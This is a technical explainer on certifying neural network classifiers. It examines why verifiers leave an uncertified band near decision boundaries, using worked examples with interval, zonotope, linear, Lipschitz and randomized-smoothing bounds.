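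PREMAP's bounds are not exact, which accounts for some of the band. But Zhang and colleagues also prove that the band can disappear. Their method can cut along inputs and also where a ReLU unit switches between zero and a positive value. Once it has cut at every unit that can switch, the network is linear within each piece, the bounds are exact, and the inner approximation equals the true preimage. A perfect verifier therefore leaves a band on a map of region certificates because the regions are boxes. Pieces whose sides lie along the boundary leave only the boundary itself uncertified.

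The obstacle is the number of pieces, which can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units. An earlier exact method took an average of 3,175 seconds for the parking network and 6,363 seconds for VCAS. PREMAP took about 1 second for each parking approximation. For VCAS, it took 11 seconds for the inner approximation and 1 second for the outer.

Cutting at ReLU units also works for images, where cutting the input space into boxes is impractical. On an MNIST classifier, Zhang and colleagues let every pixel vary by up to 0.09 and covered 75% of the correctly classified part of that region with 563 pieces. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025) made the method at least ten times faster on control tasks and extended it to convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, for traffic signs and house numbers.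 In their image tests, they varied the colours only within a patch of the picture, so the maps still cover a tiny part of the input space.

### Round and stretched certificates

A ball-shaped point certificate covers all inputs within some distance of a point, so its radius can't exceed the distance to the nearest boundary, even if the label stays the same much farther out in every other direction. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the ball with an ellipsoid, which can be longer in some directions than in others. It also stretches the diamond-shaped regions that result from measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in an input's coordinates.

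If a point lies 0.02 to the left of a vertical boundary and no other boundary is within 0.5, the largest round certificate is a disc of radius 0.02. An ellipse that extends 0.02 sideways and 0.5 up and down also fits, and its area is 25 times as large. The ellipse contains the disc, so it meets the condition Eiras and colleagues set for calling one certificate superior to another.

Stretching doesn't always help. For efficiency, their ellipsoids have axes parallel to the input axes. If the boundary runs at 45 degrees, the largest such ellipse that fits beside it is the disc, since lengthening it along one axis requires shortening it along the other. Stretching can also gain little where the boundary curves around the input. They give a two-dimensional example in which the best round and stretched certificates nearly coincide for one such input, while the stretched certificate is much larger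 for another input.

A stretched certificate does not remove the ε-band either. The ellipse beside the vertical boundary still extends only 0.02 from its centre towards the boundary, so the point remains uncertified for an ε of 0.05. The ellipse does certify larger changes parallel to the boundary, which is useful if an input is likely to vary that way. On a map of region certificates, which colours the whole area of each certificate, ellipses can also fill the space along a boundary with fewer pieces than discs.

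*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) compared boxes with slanted regions on a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical features. A box limits each feature separately, so it can't express a condition such as "the higher the age, the lower the cholesterol must be". The paper's method starts from a proof that one patient's features determine the label and extracts a more general condition that still guarantees the label. In two-feature projections, the resulting slanted regions covered larger areas than the boxes and had less restricted shapes. But in pairwise comparisons of the full 13-dimensional regions, neither kind consistently contained the other, and each certified inputs that the other left out.

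## How does a loose verifier widen the band?

A verifier with exact bounds fails only on the boxes that the decision boundary crosses. Most verifiers compute lower bounds on the margin that are too low, so they also fail on boxes that are near the boundary but have the same label throughout. This makes the white band wider than one box.

### When a box fails

If the true minimum margin in a box is μ and the looseness there is L, the verifier's lower bound is μ − L. This bound is positive only if μ > L, so a box with a single label stays white when μ ≤ L. Du and Kearfott use the same comparison in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization* for programs that search for the lowest value of a function. The program can discard a box if the lowest value in the box exceeds the best value found so far by more than the looseness.

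Failures gather near the boundary because the margin is smallest there, even if the looseness is the same everywhere. Suppose the margin grows by s for each unit of distance from the boundary, and let L be the looseness. A box whose nearest point is a distance r from the boundary has a minimum margin of s × r, so the verifier fails to certify it if r is at most L/s. If the margin between "strong left" and "strong right" grows by 0.01 every 100 feet and the looseness is 0.05, the verifier leaves an extra 500 feet uncertified on each side of the boundary. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not narrow the band, since the looseness would also grow tenfold.

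(Looseness can also exceed the margin far from any boundary, which is one way a pocket can arise.)

### Intervals and forgotten dependence

The simplest enclosure gives each value in the network a lower and an upper bound. To add two intervals, a verifier adds their lower ends and their upper ends. To subtract the second from the first, it computes the new lower end as the first's lower end minus the second's upper end, and the new upper end as the first's upper end minus the second's lower end. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

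These rules take little computation, but they lose information about how the values depend on one another. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) gives a minimal example. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0.

The same thing happens in a classifier with one input between 0 and 1 and two classes, in which the first class leads the second by

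m(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) − 0.523

Neither ReLU changes anything because x is never negative. The lead is therefore x − 0.523, and the label changes at x = 0.523. In the box from 0.6 to 0.7, the true minimum lead is 0.077. Interval arithmetic puts the first term between 1.2 and 1.4 and the second between 0.6 and 0.7, so its lower bound on the lead is 1.2 − 0.7 − 0.523 = −0.023. That bound combines the first term at x = 0.6 with the second at x = 0.7, which no single input can produce.

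The table shows the boxes around the boundary. A box gets a certificate for the first class if its whole range is positive and for the second if its whole range is negative.

| Box | True range of the lead | Interval range | With exact bounds | With interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.223 to −0.123 | −0.323 to −0.023 | second class | second class |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.123 to −0.023 | −0.223 to 0.077 | second class | white |
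| 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.023 to 0.077 | −0.123 to 0.177 | white | white |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.077 to 0.177 | −0.023 to 0.277 | first class | white |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.177 to 0.277 | 0.077 to 0.377 | first class | first class |

Exact bounds leave one white box, while interval bounds leave three, covering 0.4 to 0.7. With boxes of width 0.01, exact bounds leave only the box from 0.52 to 0.53 white, while interval bounds leave 0.51 to 0.54. The smaller boxes make the interval band ten times narrower, but it is still three times as wide as the band left by exact bounds.

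The factor of three comes from the weights. The two terms change at rates of 2 and −1, so the lead changes at a rate of 1. Interval arithmetic adds the sizes of the two rates and gets 3, so its range is always three times as wide as the true one. The range shifts by one box width from each box to the next, so three consecutive ranges contain zero. If a network computed the same lead using the formula ReLU(11x) − ReLU(10x) − 0.523, the factor would be 21. At a box width of 0.01, its band would run from 0.42 to 0.63, although it gives every input the same label and margin as the original network.

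Depth can make the widening much worse. Durand gives the example of a square rotated repeatedly by 45 degrees. An upright box around the rotated square has sides √2 times as long, and the next rotation starts from that larger box. After ten rotations, the computed box is 32 times as wide as the true set. If ten layers of a network applied these rotations and the margin were one of the final coordinates minus a constant, the band would be 32 times as wide as the input box.

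### Zonotopes, linear bounds and ReLUs that may switch

Two other kinds of enclosure track shared inputs. A zonotope represents every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. For the box from 0.6 to 0.7, the input is x = 0.65 + 0.05e. Then 2x is 1.3 + 0.1e, the difference is 0.65 + 0.05e, and the minimum lead is 0.077, which is exact.

The verifiers DeepPoly and CROWN use linear bounds, which enclose each neuron's output between two linear functions of the previous layer's values. They start from the margin and substitute these functions layer by layer until only the inputs remain. Here the substitution gives 2x − x − 0.523 = x − 0.523, so the bound is again exact.

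Both methods succeed because each ReLU stays on, meaning that its input is never negative. A ReLU that is on throughout a box returns its input unchanged, and one that is off throughout returns zero. In both cases it is linear within the box, so these methods can represent it exactly. If its input can be positive or negative within the box, its graph has a bend, and the verifier has to enclose that graph with straight lines.

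Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, work through a small network where this happens. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in a box centred on (0.3, 0.4), with x₁ between 0 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.7. The first layer computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

and applies a ReLU to each. Interval arithmetic puts h₁ between 0.1 and 1.3 and h₂ between −0.7 and 0.5. That rectangle includes the point (1.3, 0.5), which no input can produce, because h₁ reaches 1.3 only when both inputs are at their maximum, and h₂ is then −0.1. The final layer gives two scores with interval ranges of 0.6 to 2.3 and −1.3 to 1.6. These overlap, so interval bounds don't certify the box. Singh and colleagues note that they would have done so if the box had extended 0.15 from its centre in each direction instead of 0.3.

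To compare the methods on a single number, replace the final layer with the margin

m = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂)

The true minimum is 0.1, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, but reaching it would require x₁ to be 0 in the first term and 0.6 in the second.

For the zonotope, x₁ = 0.3 + 0.3e₁ and x₂ = 0.4 + 0.3e₂. Therefore

h₁ = 0.7 + 0.3e₁ + 0.3e₂

h₂ = −0.1 + 0.3e₁ − 0.3e₂

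The first ReLU is always on, so h₁ passes through unchanged. The second may switch. If its input runs from l to u, the zonotope encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), here 5/12, and adds a new unknown e₃ to cover the space between them:

ReLU(h₂) = (5/12)h₂ + 0.146 + 0.146e₃

Subtracting this from h₁ gives 0.596 + 0.175e₁ + 0.425e₂ − 0.146e₃. The minimum is −0.15, when e₁ and e₂ are −1 and e₃ is 1.

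With linear bounds, the upper and lower lines need not be parallel. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, as it does for the zonotope. The lower line is either zero or the input itself, and DeepPoly uses whichever encloses the smaller area. Because m subtracts ReLU(h₂), a lower bound on m needs the upper line:

m ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (5/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.7)

The right-hand side is also lowest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals −0.15.

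| Method | Keeps track of shared inputs | Lower bound on m | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | no | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Zonotope | yes | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| Linear bounds | yes | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| Exact | yes | 0.10 | 0 |

Keeping track of the shared inputs halves the looseness, and the remaining 0.25 comes from the ReLU that may switch. At the input where the margin is lowest, h₂ is −0.1 and its ReLU gives 0, but the upper line is at 0.25.

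The more elaborate method isn't always tighter. If the network added ReLU(h₂) instead of subtracting it, the true minimum would still be 0.1. Interval arithmetic and linear bounds would both find it exactly because both can use the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. The zonotope's lower line drops to −0.29, so its bound would be only 0.058. Interval bounds also take little compute, and Singh and colleagues report that many verifiers try them first and run a more compute-intensive method only on what remains.

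### How fast the looseness shrinks

Since smaller boxes reduce both the margin's range and the looseness, the width of the band depends on how fast the looseness shrinks. Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, measure this by the convergence order. A bounding method has order β if a constant K exists such that, for every box of width w,

looseness ≤ K × w^β

For the interval bounds on ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) − 0.523, the looseness equals w, so both β and K are 1.

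Near a boundary where the margin has slope s, the extra band on each side is at most K × w^β / s wide. Dividing by the box width w gives the band's width in boxes, K × w^(β−1) / s. At order 1 (β = 1), this is K/s however small the boxes are, so the band stays too wide by the same factor. At order 2 (β = 2), it is K × w / s, which falls to zero as the boxes shrink, until almost the only white boxes left are those the boundary crosses.

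The next table counts white boxes for the margin x − 0.523 under four levels of looseness:

| Box width w | Number of boxes | Exact | Looseness w | Looseness 10w | Looseness 10w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 21 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 1 | 3 | 21 | 1 |

With a looseness of 10w, none of the largest boxes can be certified, because their looseness is 1 and no margin in the input space is that large. Some smaller boxes can be certified, but the band never gets narrower than 21 boxes. With a looseness of 10w², the band's excess width has already disappeared when the boxes are 0.01 wide.

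Linear bounds on a ReLU network don't have order 2 in every box. If a ReLU's input runs from −w/2 to w/2, the upper line is w/4 above the true graph at zero, so the error there is proportional to w. But as the boxes get smaller, a smaller share of them contains an input at which a given ReLU switches. With two inputs and k boxes per side, the decision boundary crosses roughly k boxes, while the line along which a ReLU switches usually meets the boundary at isolated points. Only a few boxes near each such point have both a small margin and a ReLU that may switch, and their number doesn't grow with k. With three inputs, the two surfaces usually meet along a curve, which passes through roughly k boxes, while the boundary crosses roughly k². So when the boxes are small enough, almost all the boxes that linear bounds leave uncertified are ones the boundary crosses.

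Some methods have order 1 by design. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) enclose a curved activation function, such as the sigmoid, between two staircases. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to the width of the steps. With fine enough steps, their method can therefore prove any true statement whose minimum margin is above zero, but smaller margins require narrower steps.

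Looseness also changes how many boxes per side we would infer from the 17.2% of the HCAS map that is white. With exact bounds and the four flat boundaries assumed earlier, the estimate was between about 23 and 70. If CRAFT's bounds made every band three times as wide as exact bounds would, the estimate would be between about 70 and 209.

### The cluster problem

Programs that search for the lowest value of a function have a similar difficulty. They keep a list of boxes that could contain the minimum, cut them into smaller boxes, and discard any box where the lower bound on the function is above the best value found so far. Near the minimum, the function is only slightly above its lowest value, so loose bounds can't rule out the boxes there. A cluster of small boxes remains around the minimum, which Du and Kearfott call the cluster problem.

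They tested this on the function (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 1)², which has its minimum of 0 at (−1, 1). They bounded it once with a first-order method and once with a second-order one, which uses the function's value at the centre of the box and a bound on its slopes. The table gives the number of boxes left when the program stopped:

| Largest box width allowed at the end | First-order bounds | Second-order bounds |
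|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 119 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 236 | 12 |
| 0.025 | 467 | 14 |
| 0.0125 | 927 | 12 |
| 0.00625 | 1,057 | 11 |

With first-order bounds, the number of boxes nearly doubled each time the width halved, except at the last step. With second-order bounds, the number of boxes hardly changed.

These counts don't carry over directly to decision boundaries, because a smooth function is flat at its minimum, while a margin usually crosses zero with a slope. If the function rises as λr²/2 at a distance r from the minimum and the bound on a box of width w is loose by K × w, the program can't discard boxes closer than √(2Kw/λ). That distance is √(2K/(λw)) boxes, which grows without limit as w shrinks. With K equal to λ, it is 14 boxes at a width of 0.01 and 141 at a width of 0.0001. For a margin with slope s, the corresponding distance is K/s boxes at every width, so first-order bounds leave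 a band that is too wide by a constant factor.

Looser bounds can also suffice when optimisation has constraints. *The Cluster Problem in Constrained Global Optimization* gives conditions under which first-order bounds are enough to mitigate clustering.

The amount of work also depends on the constant K, so two methods of the same order can need very different amounts. Wechsung and colleagues assume that the minimum lies at the centre of a box. They show that second-order bounds can then leave a single box around the minimum if K is at most λ/8, where λ is here the smallest curvature of the function at its minimum in any direction. If K is up to twice that, their upper limit is 1 + 2n boxes for n inputs, or 1,569 boxes for a 784-pixel MNIST image. For K well above that, the limit grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

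Second-order bounds save more work in searching for a minimum than in mapping a decision region. According to *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020), the work needed to find a minimum to within a tolerance ε generally grows as a power of 1/ε with first-order bounds, but only as the logarithm of 1/ε with second-order bounds. Mapping doesn't get this saving because even with exact bounds, every box along the boundary must be split again.

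### Cutting inputs or cutting at neurons

Domain splitting is one form of branch and bound, which divides a problem whenever its bound is inconclusive. Another form, which PREMAP can use, splits on neurons by treating the cases where a ReLU is on and off as separate problems.

The margin m = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂) is an example of both. On the whole box, the linear lower bound is −0.15, although the true minimum is 0.1. Cutting x₁ at 0.3 gives a bound of 0.067 for the right half, which certifies it, and −0.033 for the left half. Cutting the left half at 0.15 gives bounds of 0.06 and 0.09, so two cuts certify the whole box.

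Splitting the inputs once, by the sign of h₂ at the second neuron, is enough to find the exact minimum of m. If h₂ is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and m is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.1. If h₂ is positive, m is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. The split runs along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where the ReLU switches, while axis-aligned boxes can only approximate that line in steps.

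Cutting at neurons tightens the bounds for a tile of fixed size. This can remove white areas caused by loose bounds, but a tile that the decision boundary crosses stays white unless the tile itself is divided. Cutting inputs tightens the bounds and makes the tiles smaller, so it narrows the whole band.

Input cuts suit networks with few inputs because each cut can narrow the ranges of many neurons at once. In a toy network from Durand, a single cut shrinks the computed output range from [0, 22] to [2, 20]. The choice of input also matters, and Durand's thesis develops a rule that uses the linear bounds to choose which input to cut next. A first-order method certifies a box once its width falls below μ/K, where μ is the box's minimum margin. If the margin is equally small throughout a three-input region, halving μ multiplies the number of boxes by eight.

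For images, verifiers usually split the problem into cases by whether a neuron is on or off. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU that may switch, a standard linear solver can find the exact minimum in each case. But 50 such ReLUs have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Many of these will be impossible for any input in the box, and good bounds can settle large groups of the others without checking each one.

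### What separate treatment of neurons cannot capture

Tighter bounds on each neuron would reduce the number of cuts, but there is a limit to how tight they can get. The smallest convex shape (one without dents or holes) that contains a ReLU's graph between l and u is a triangle. Its upper edge is the line DeepPoly uses, and its two lower edges are zero and the input. Using all three edges gives tighter bounds than choosing one lower line, but requires solving a linear program.

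Even the triangle can be too loose when neurons are related. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network has two identical neurons that it subtracts from each other:

m = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.3

The margin is always 0.3, but a relaxation that treats the neurons separately gives a lower bound of −0.2, because at x = 0 it allows the first neuron to be 0 while the second is at the top of its triangle, at 0.5. The triangle is the tightest convex shape for a single ReLU, so no method that encloses the two neurons separately in convex shapes can do better. A method that encloses them together can use the fact that their outputs are equal and get a bound of 0.3. Splitting the interval at x = 0 also gives 0.3, because each ReLU is linear on each half.

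Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) explain in *PRIMA* that the combined shape for a layer is much larger than the tightest convex shape around the layer's possible outputs, and the resulting error can grow exponentially with depth. Computing the tightest shape for a whole layer takes exponential time in the number of neurons, so PRIMA takes overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons, computes an approximate joint enclosure for each, and combines the results. It certified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, and up to 30% and 34% more on networks with the smooth sigmoid and tanh activations. The networks were the same, so the white inputs that gained a certificate had been white only because the earlier methods were loose.

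PRIMA is still incomplete because it doesn't capture every relation between neurons in different groups, so some looseness remains. Researchers can also reduce looseness by training networks whose bounds are easy to compute, though this changes the classifier.

### Why there is no fast way to get exact bounds

The remaining option is to compute exact bounds for every box. But complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

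One of those problems is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Suppose a formula consists of several conditions that must all hold, such as "A or not B or C". We can build a network with an input between 0 and 1 for each letter, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For this condition, the network computes

s = a + (1 − b) + c

and then ReLU(1 − s), which is zero if s is at least 1. When every input is exactly 0 or 1, that happens precisely when the condition holds. To penalise values in between, the network also computes a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each input a, which is zero only at 0 and 1 and positive between them.

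The margin is the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only if some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. So a verifier that proves the margin is positive throughout the box also proves that the formula can never be true. The network is small and easy to write down, but the verifier may have to rule out an enormous number of combinations.

A network can be hard to verify even if it is narrow and has as few inputs as a collision-avoidance network. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that verification is NP-complete even for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons in each hidden layer. In their construction, the network simulates a computer step by step, so longer computations need more layers rather than wider ones.

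Limiting the depth as well as the number of inputs helps more. Li and colleagues use a solver that proposes combinations of on and off states and checks whether any input in the box can produce them. When a combination is impossible, the solver finds a small group of states that makes it impossible and excludes every combination containing that group. They prove that the number of inputs limits how large the group needs to be. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of rounds of proposing and checking then grows only as a power of the network's size. The exponent increases with the number of inputs and the number of layers, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful for a moderately deep network.

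Bournez and colleagues also consider applying the same network repeatedly to its own output. With no limit on the number of repetitions, no program can decide in every case whether the output ever enters a given region. The HCAS network is a monDEQ, which also works by repetition, but the result doesn't apply to it directly. The constraint on a monDEQ's weights guarantees that each input has exactly one fixpoint, while the networks in the proof can keep computing for as long as the computer they simulate runs.

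## Do Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing leave the same band?

The verifiers discussed so far compute new bounds for every box. Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing avoid this work. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the margin can change anywhere in the input space, while randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote under random noise. Both give point certificates, usually with ε measured as a straight-line distance, so both leave at least a strip of width ε uncertified on each side of a boundary. They differ in how much they add to that strip and in which classifier's boundary the strip follows.

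### A limit on how fast the margin changes

If K is a Lipschitz bound for the margin, moving the input by a distance r changes the margin by at most K × r. If the margin at a point is greater than Kε, it can't fall to zero within a distance ε, so the point gets a certificate.

Suppose the margin grows by g for each unit of distance from the boundary. At distance t it equals gt, so the test certifies the point when

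gt > Kε

and the white band extends Kε/g to each side. For g = 1, K = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.4. A perfect verifier would leave 0.1, so the other 0.3 comes from the method. Only the ratio K/g matters, so rescaling the scores doesn't help here either.

K has to cover the steepest part of the whole input space, so one steep spot widens the band along every boundary, however far away. The usual calculation makes K larger still, because it finds the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance and multiplies these factors. Suppose the first layer triples one coordinate and divides another by three, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so K could be 1, but multiplying their factors gives 9.

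Global Lipschitz bounds are useless for certifying ordinary networks. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports a global bound of more than ten million for a normally trained CIFAR-10 image classifier, while its lower estimate of the steepness near individual images averaged 96. With a gap that large, the uncertified band covers everything, and the bound certified none of the test images at ε = 0.14.

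A large margin can't certify an image if we don't know how steeply the margin can fall. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In the ordinary network, the margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. In the network built to have a small Lipschitz constant, it falls slowly, and the certificate reaches a distance of 0.24.

### GloRo networks and the abstain class

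Leino and colleagues build the test into the classifier. Their GloRo networks have one extra class, which means "abstain". Its score is the highest rival score after adding the most that the rival could gain on the predicted class within a distance ε:

abstain score = (highest rival score) + Kε

If K differs between pairs of classes, the network adds Kε to each rival's score, using the K for that pair, and takes the largest sum as the abstain score. With K = 4 and ε = 0.1, scores of 2.0 and 1.7 give an abstain score of 1.7 + 0.4 = 2.1, which exceeds 2.0, so the network abstains. If the rival had scored 1.5, the abstain score would be 1.9, and the network would output the first class with a guarantee.

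On the decision boundary the top two scores are equal, so the abstain score is higher than both. The network also abstains everywhere within ε of the boundary, because any label it gives is guaranteed out to that distance. Two inputs with different labels are therefore more than 2ε apart. In the example with g = 1 and K = 4, the band extends 0.4 to each side and separates the labels by 0.8, four times the guaranteed 0.2. The classifier outputs "abstain" in this band, which a map of point certificates would show as white.

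The extra class also changes training. "Abstain" is never the correct answer for a training image, so ordinary training penalises the network for abstaining. This pushes the boundary away from the training images and discourages unnecessary steepness. For the GloRo network trained on CIFAR-10, the global bound was 15.8 and the lower estimate of the steepness near images averaged 3.7. If the margin fell at a rate of 3.7 all the way to the boundary, the band would be about 4.3 times as wide as necessary. The GloRo network classified 77.0% of test images correctly, and 58.4% of test images were both correctly classified and certified robust. The ordinary network classified 85.7% correctly.

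A global bound need not be worse than a local one, which holds only near one point. Leino and colleagues prove that if local bounds can certify a finite set of points for one network, there is another classifier that gives those points the same labels and for which a single global bound certifies them all. The proof doesn't show that training will find that classifier. A global bound takes less computation because it is calculated only once, after training. Once it had been calculated, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds.

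All this depends on K being a true upper bound. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's stretch factor, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a K that is too small. If g and the true K are both 1 but the program uses 0.8, then for ε = 0.1 the band extends only 0.08 to each side. This band is narrower than a perfect verifier's, but the certificates for points between 0.08 and 0.1 from the boundary are false. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, while attacks found counterexamples within that distance for an even larger share.

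### The corner problem

Even if K equals the slope, a Lipschitz certificate can leave too much white where the boundary has a corner. Leino shows this with two inputs and the margin function

m(x) = max(x₁, x₂)

The classifier outputs class 1 where m is positive and class 0 where it is negative, so class 0 occupies the quadrant where both inputs are negative. The boundary is an L with its corner at the origin. Moving by a distance r changes m by at most r, so K = 1. Beside the straight parts of the L, the slope is also 1, so the band extends exactly ε to each side.

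The certified frontier (the points that only just get a certificate) differs from the true frontier (the points exactly ε from the boundary) at the corner. The certified frontier is the line where m = ε, which has a sharp corner at (ε, ε). The true frontier is a quarter circle of radius ε there, because the origin is the nearest part of the boundary to any point with two positive inputs. With ε = 0.1, the point (0.09, 0.09) has a margin of 0.09, so it gets no certificate, although it is 0.127 from the boundary.

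The square of side ε opposite the corner is therefore entirely white, while only the quarter disc inside it deserves to be. With d inputs, the square becomes a cube of volume ε^d, and the quarter disc becomes the part of a ball where all the coordinates are positive. That is one of 2^d equal parts of the ball, so the share of the cube that is truly non-robust is

π^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) × 2^d)

where Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions.

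| Inputs | Truly non-robust share of the cube | Farthest white point from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 1.41ε |
| 3 | 0.524 | 1.73ε |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 3.16ε |

With two inputs, most of the uncertified region at the corner is justified, but with ten, 99.75% of it consists of robust points that should have been certified. These figures come from a thought experiment in which d flat surfaces meet at right angles, where d is the number of inputs. Leino doesn't measure how often trained networks have such corners.

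The problem arises because a network with piecewise linear scores also has a piecewise linear margin. A line along which the margin is constant therefore consists of straight pieces, which can approximate a curve but never match it exactly. Leino proves that bounds on the local slope don't remove the problem, and he argues less formally that two well-known relaxation methods also produce frontiers with flat sides. Complete verifiers avoid the problem but take exponential time.

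More pieces help. Adding a third term to the margin,

m(x) = max(x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/√2)

leaves every label unchanged and K still equal to 1, but it cuts off the sharp corner of the frontier. The point (0.09, 0.09) now has a margin of 0.127 and gets its certificate. This one extra piece removes 80% of the unnecessary white in the square.

Leino generated points just outside the ε-band of such a corner and trained networks on them. Two hidden neurons are enough to represent the ideal boundary, but a trained network with 20 still failed to certify all the points, and only the one with 200 came close. The smaller networks learned a blunter corner, which moves the boundary itself, so a corner problem may show up as lost accuracy instead of extra uncertified area. Training also favors rounding off only the corners near training points, so a new input near another corner may go uncertified.

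### When the score is the distance

Leino also proves that for any decision boundary that a function with a finite Lipschitz constant can produce, another such function has the same boundary and lets the Lipschitz test certify exactly the robust points. The weakness is therefore not inherent to Lipschitz certificates.

The construction gives the predicted class a score equal to d(x), the distance from x to the boundary, and every other class a score of zero. The difference between two scores then never changes by more than the distance the input moves. If x and x′ have the same label, their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between them. If they have different labels, the straight line from x to x′ crosses the boundary at some point a. Since d(x) is at most the distance from x to a, and d(x′) is at most the distance from a to x′, d(x) + d(x′) is at most the distance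 from x to x′. Hence K = 1, and the test certifies x when d(x) is at least ε, which is the definition of a robust point.

With two classes, one can write this as a single score, the signed distance, which is the distance to the boundary counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope is 1 everywhere near the boundary, so g = K and the excess Kε/g − ε is zero. Its level lines correctly form arcs around Leino's corner.

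The theorem doesn't provide a way to compute d(x). For an existing network, finding the nearest boundary point is as hard as complete verification, so the practical approach is to train a network whose score behaves like a distance, which Brau and colleagues call a signed-distance classifier. A bound of 1 on the slope guarantees only that the score never exceeds the distance. If a smooth score's slope is exactly 1 throughout a neighbourhood of the boundary, the score equals the signed distance near the boundary. Brau and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof that networks with ReLU units and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as desired on a bounded region. A large enough piecewise-linear network can therefore make the excess as small as desired, but cannot eliminate it at a corner.

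### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing gets a Lipschitz bound without restricting the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a smoothed classifier from any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier labels an input x by running the base classifier on many copies of x, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and returning the most common label.

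Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed label stays the same within a distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.25 and 84% of the votes agree, R is 0.25. At 97.7% it is 0.5.

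If the boundary is flat and x lies at distance t from it, a vote changes only when the noise toward the boundary exceeds t, so p_A = Φ(t/σ) and the certified radius R is exactly t. The smoothed classifier then has the same boundary as the base classifier, and with unlimited votes the band on a map of point certificates extends exactly ε to each side. No method can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because a flat boundary at distance R could have produced the same probabilities.

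### Abstentions

Finding p_A exactly would take unlimited votes, so the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues works from samples. It first guesses the top class from 100 votes. It then draws a fresh sample, usually of 100,000, and calculates a lower confidence bound on p_A that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If that bound is above one half, the procedure replaces p_A with it in the radius formula. Otherwise it abstains.

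For a flat boundary we can estimate where this happens. Close to the boundary, p_A is about 0.5 + 0.4t/σ. The observed share of n votes has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, and an error probability of 0.001 requires it to be 3.09 standard deviations above one half. The program therefore abstains about half the time at

t = (3.09 × 0.5/√n) × σ/0.4

which is 0.12σ for 1,000 votes and 0.012σ for 100,000. Abstentions are more frequent nearer the boundary and rarer farther out, so this band has a blurred edge that changes from one run to the next. A hundred times as many votes makes it ten times narrower.

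A separate procedure that takes less computation only predicts the label, and abstains when the top two counts are too close. With σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs when it used 100 votes per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in votes cut abstentions by a factor of three or four, near the √10 expected from the formula for images spread evenly across the boundary.

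These figures are for finding any certificate at all. A certificate for a given ε needs a higher bound on p_A, and the sampling error then adds to the ε-band. With σ and ε both 0.1 and a flat boundary, the white half-width is about 0.116 for 1,000 votes and 0.1015 for 100,000. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the confidence bound stays below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. A map for an ε above that would be completely white, even far from any boundary.

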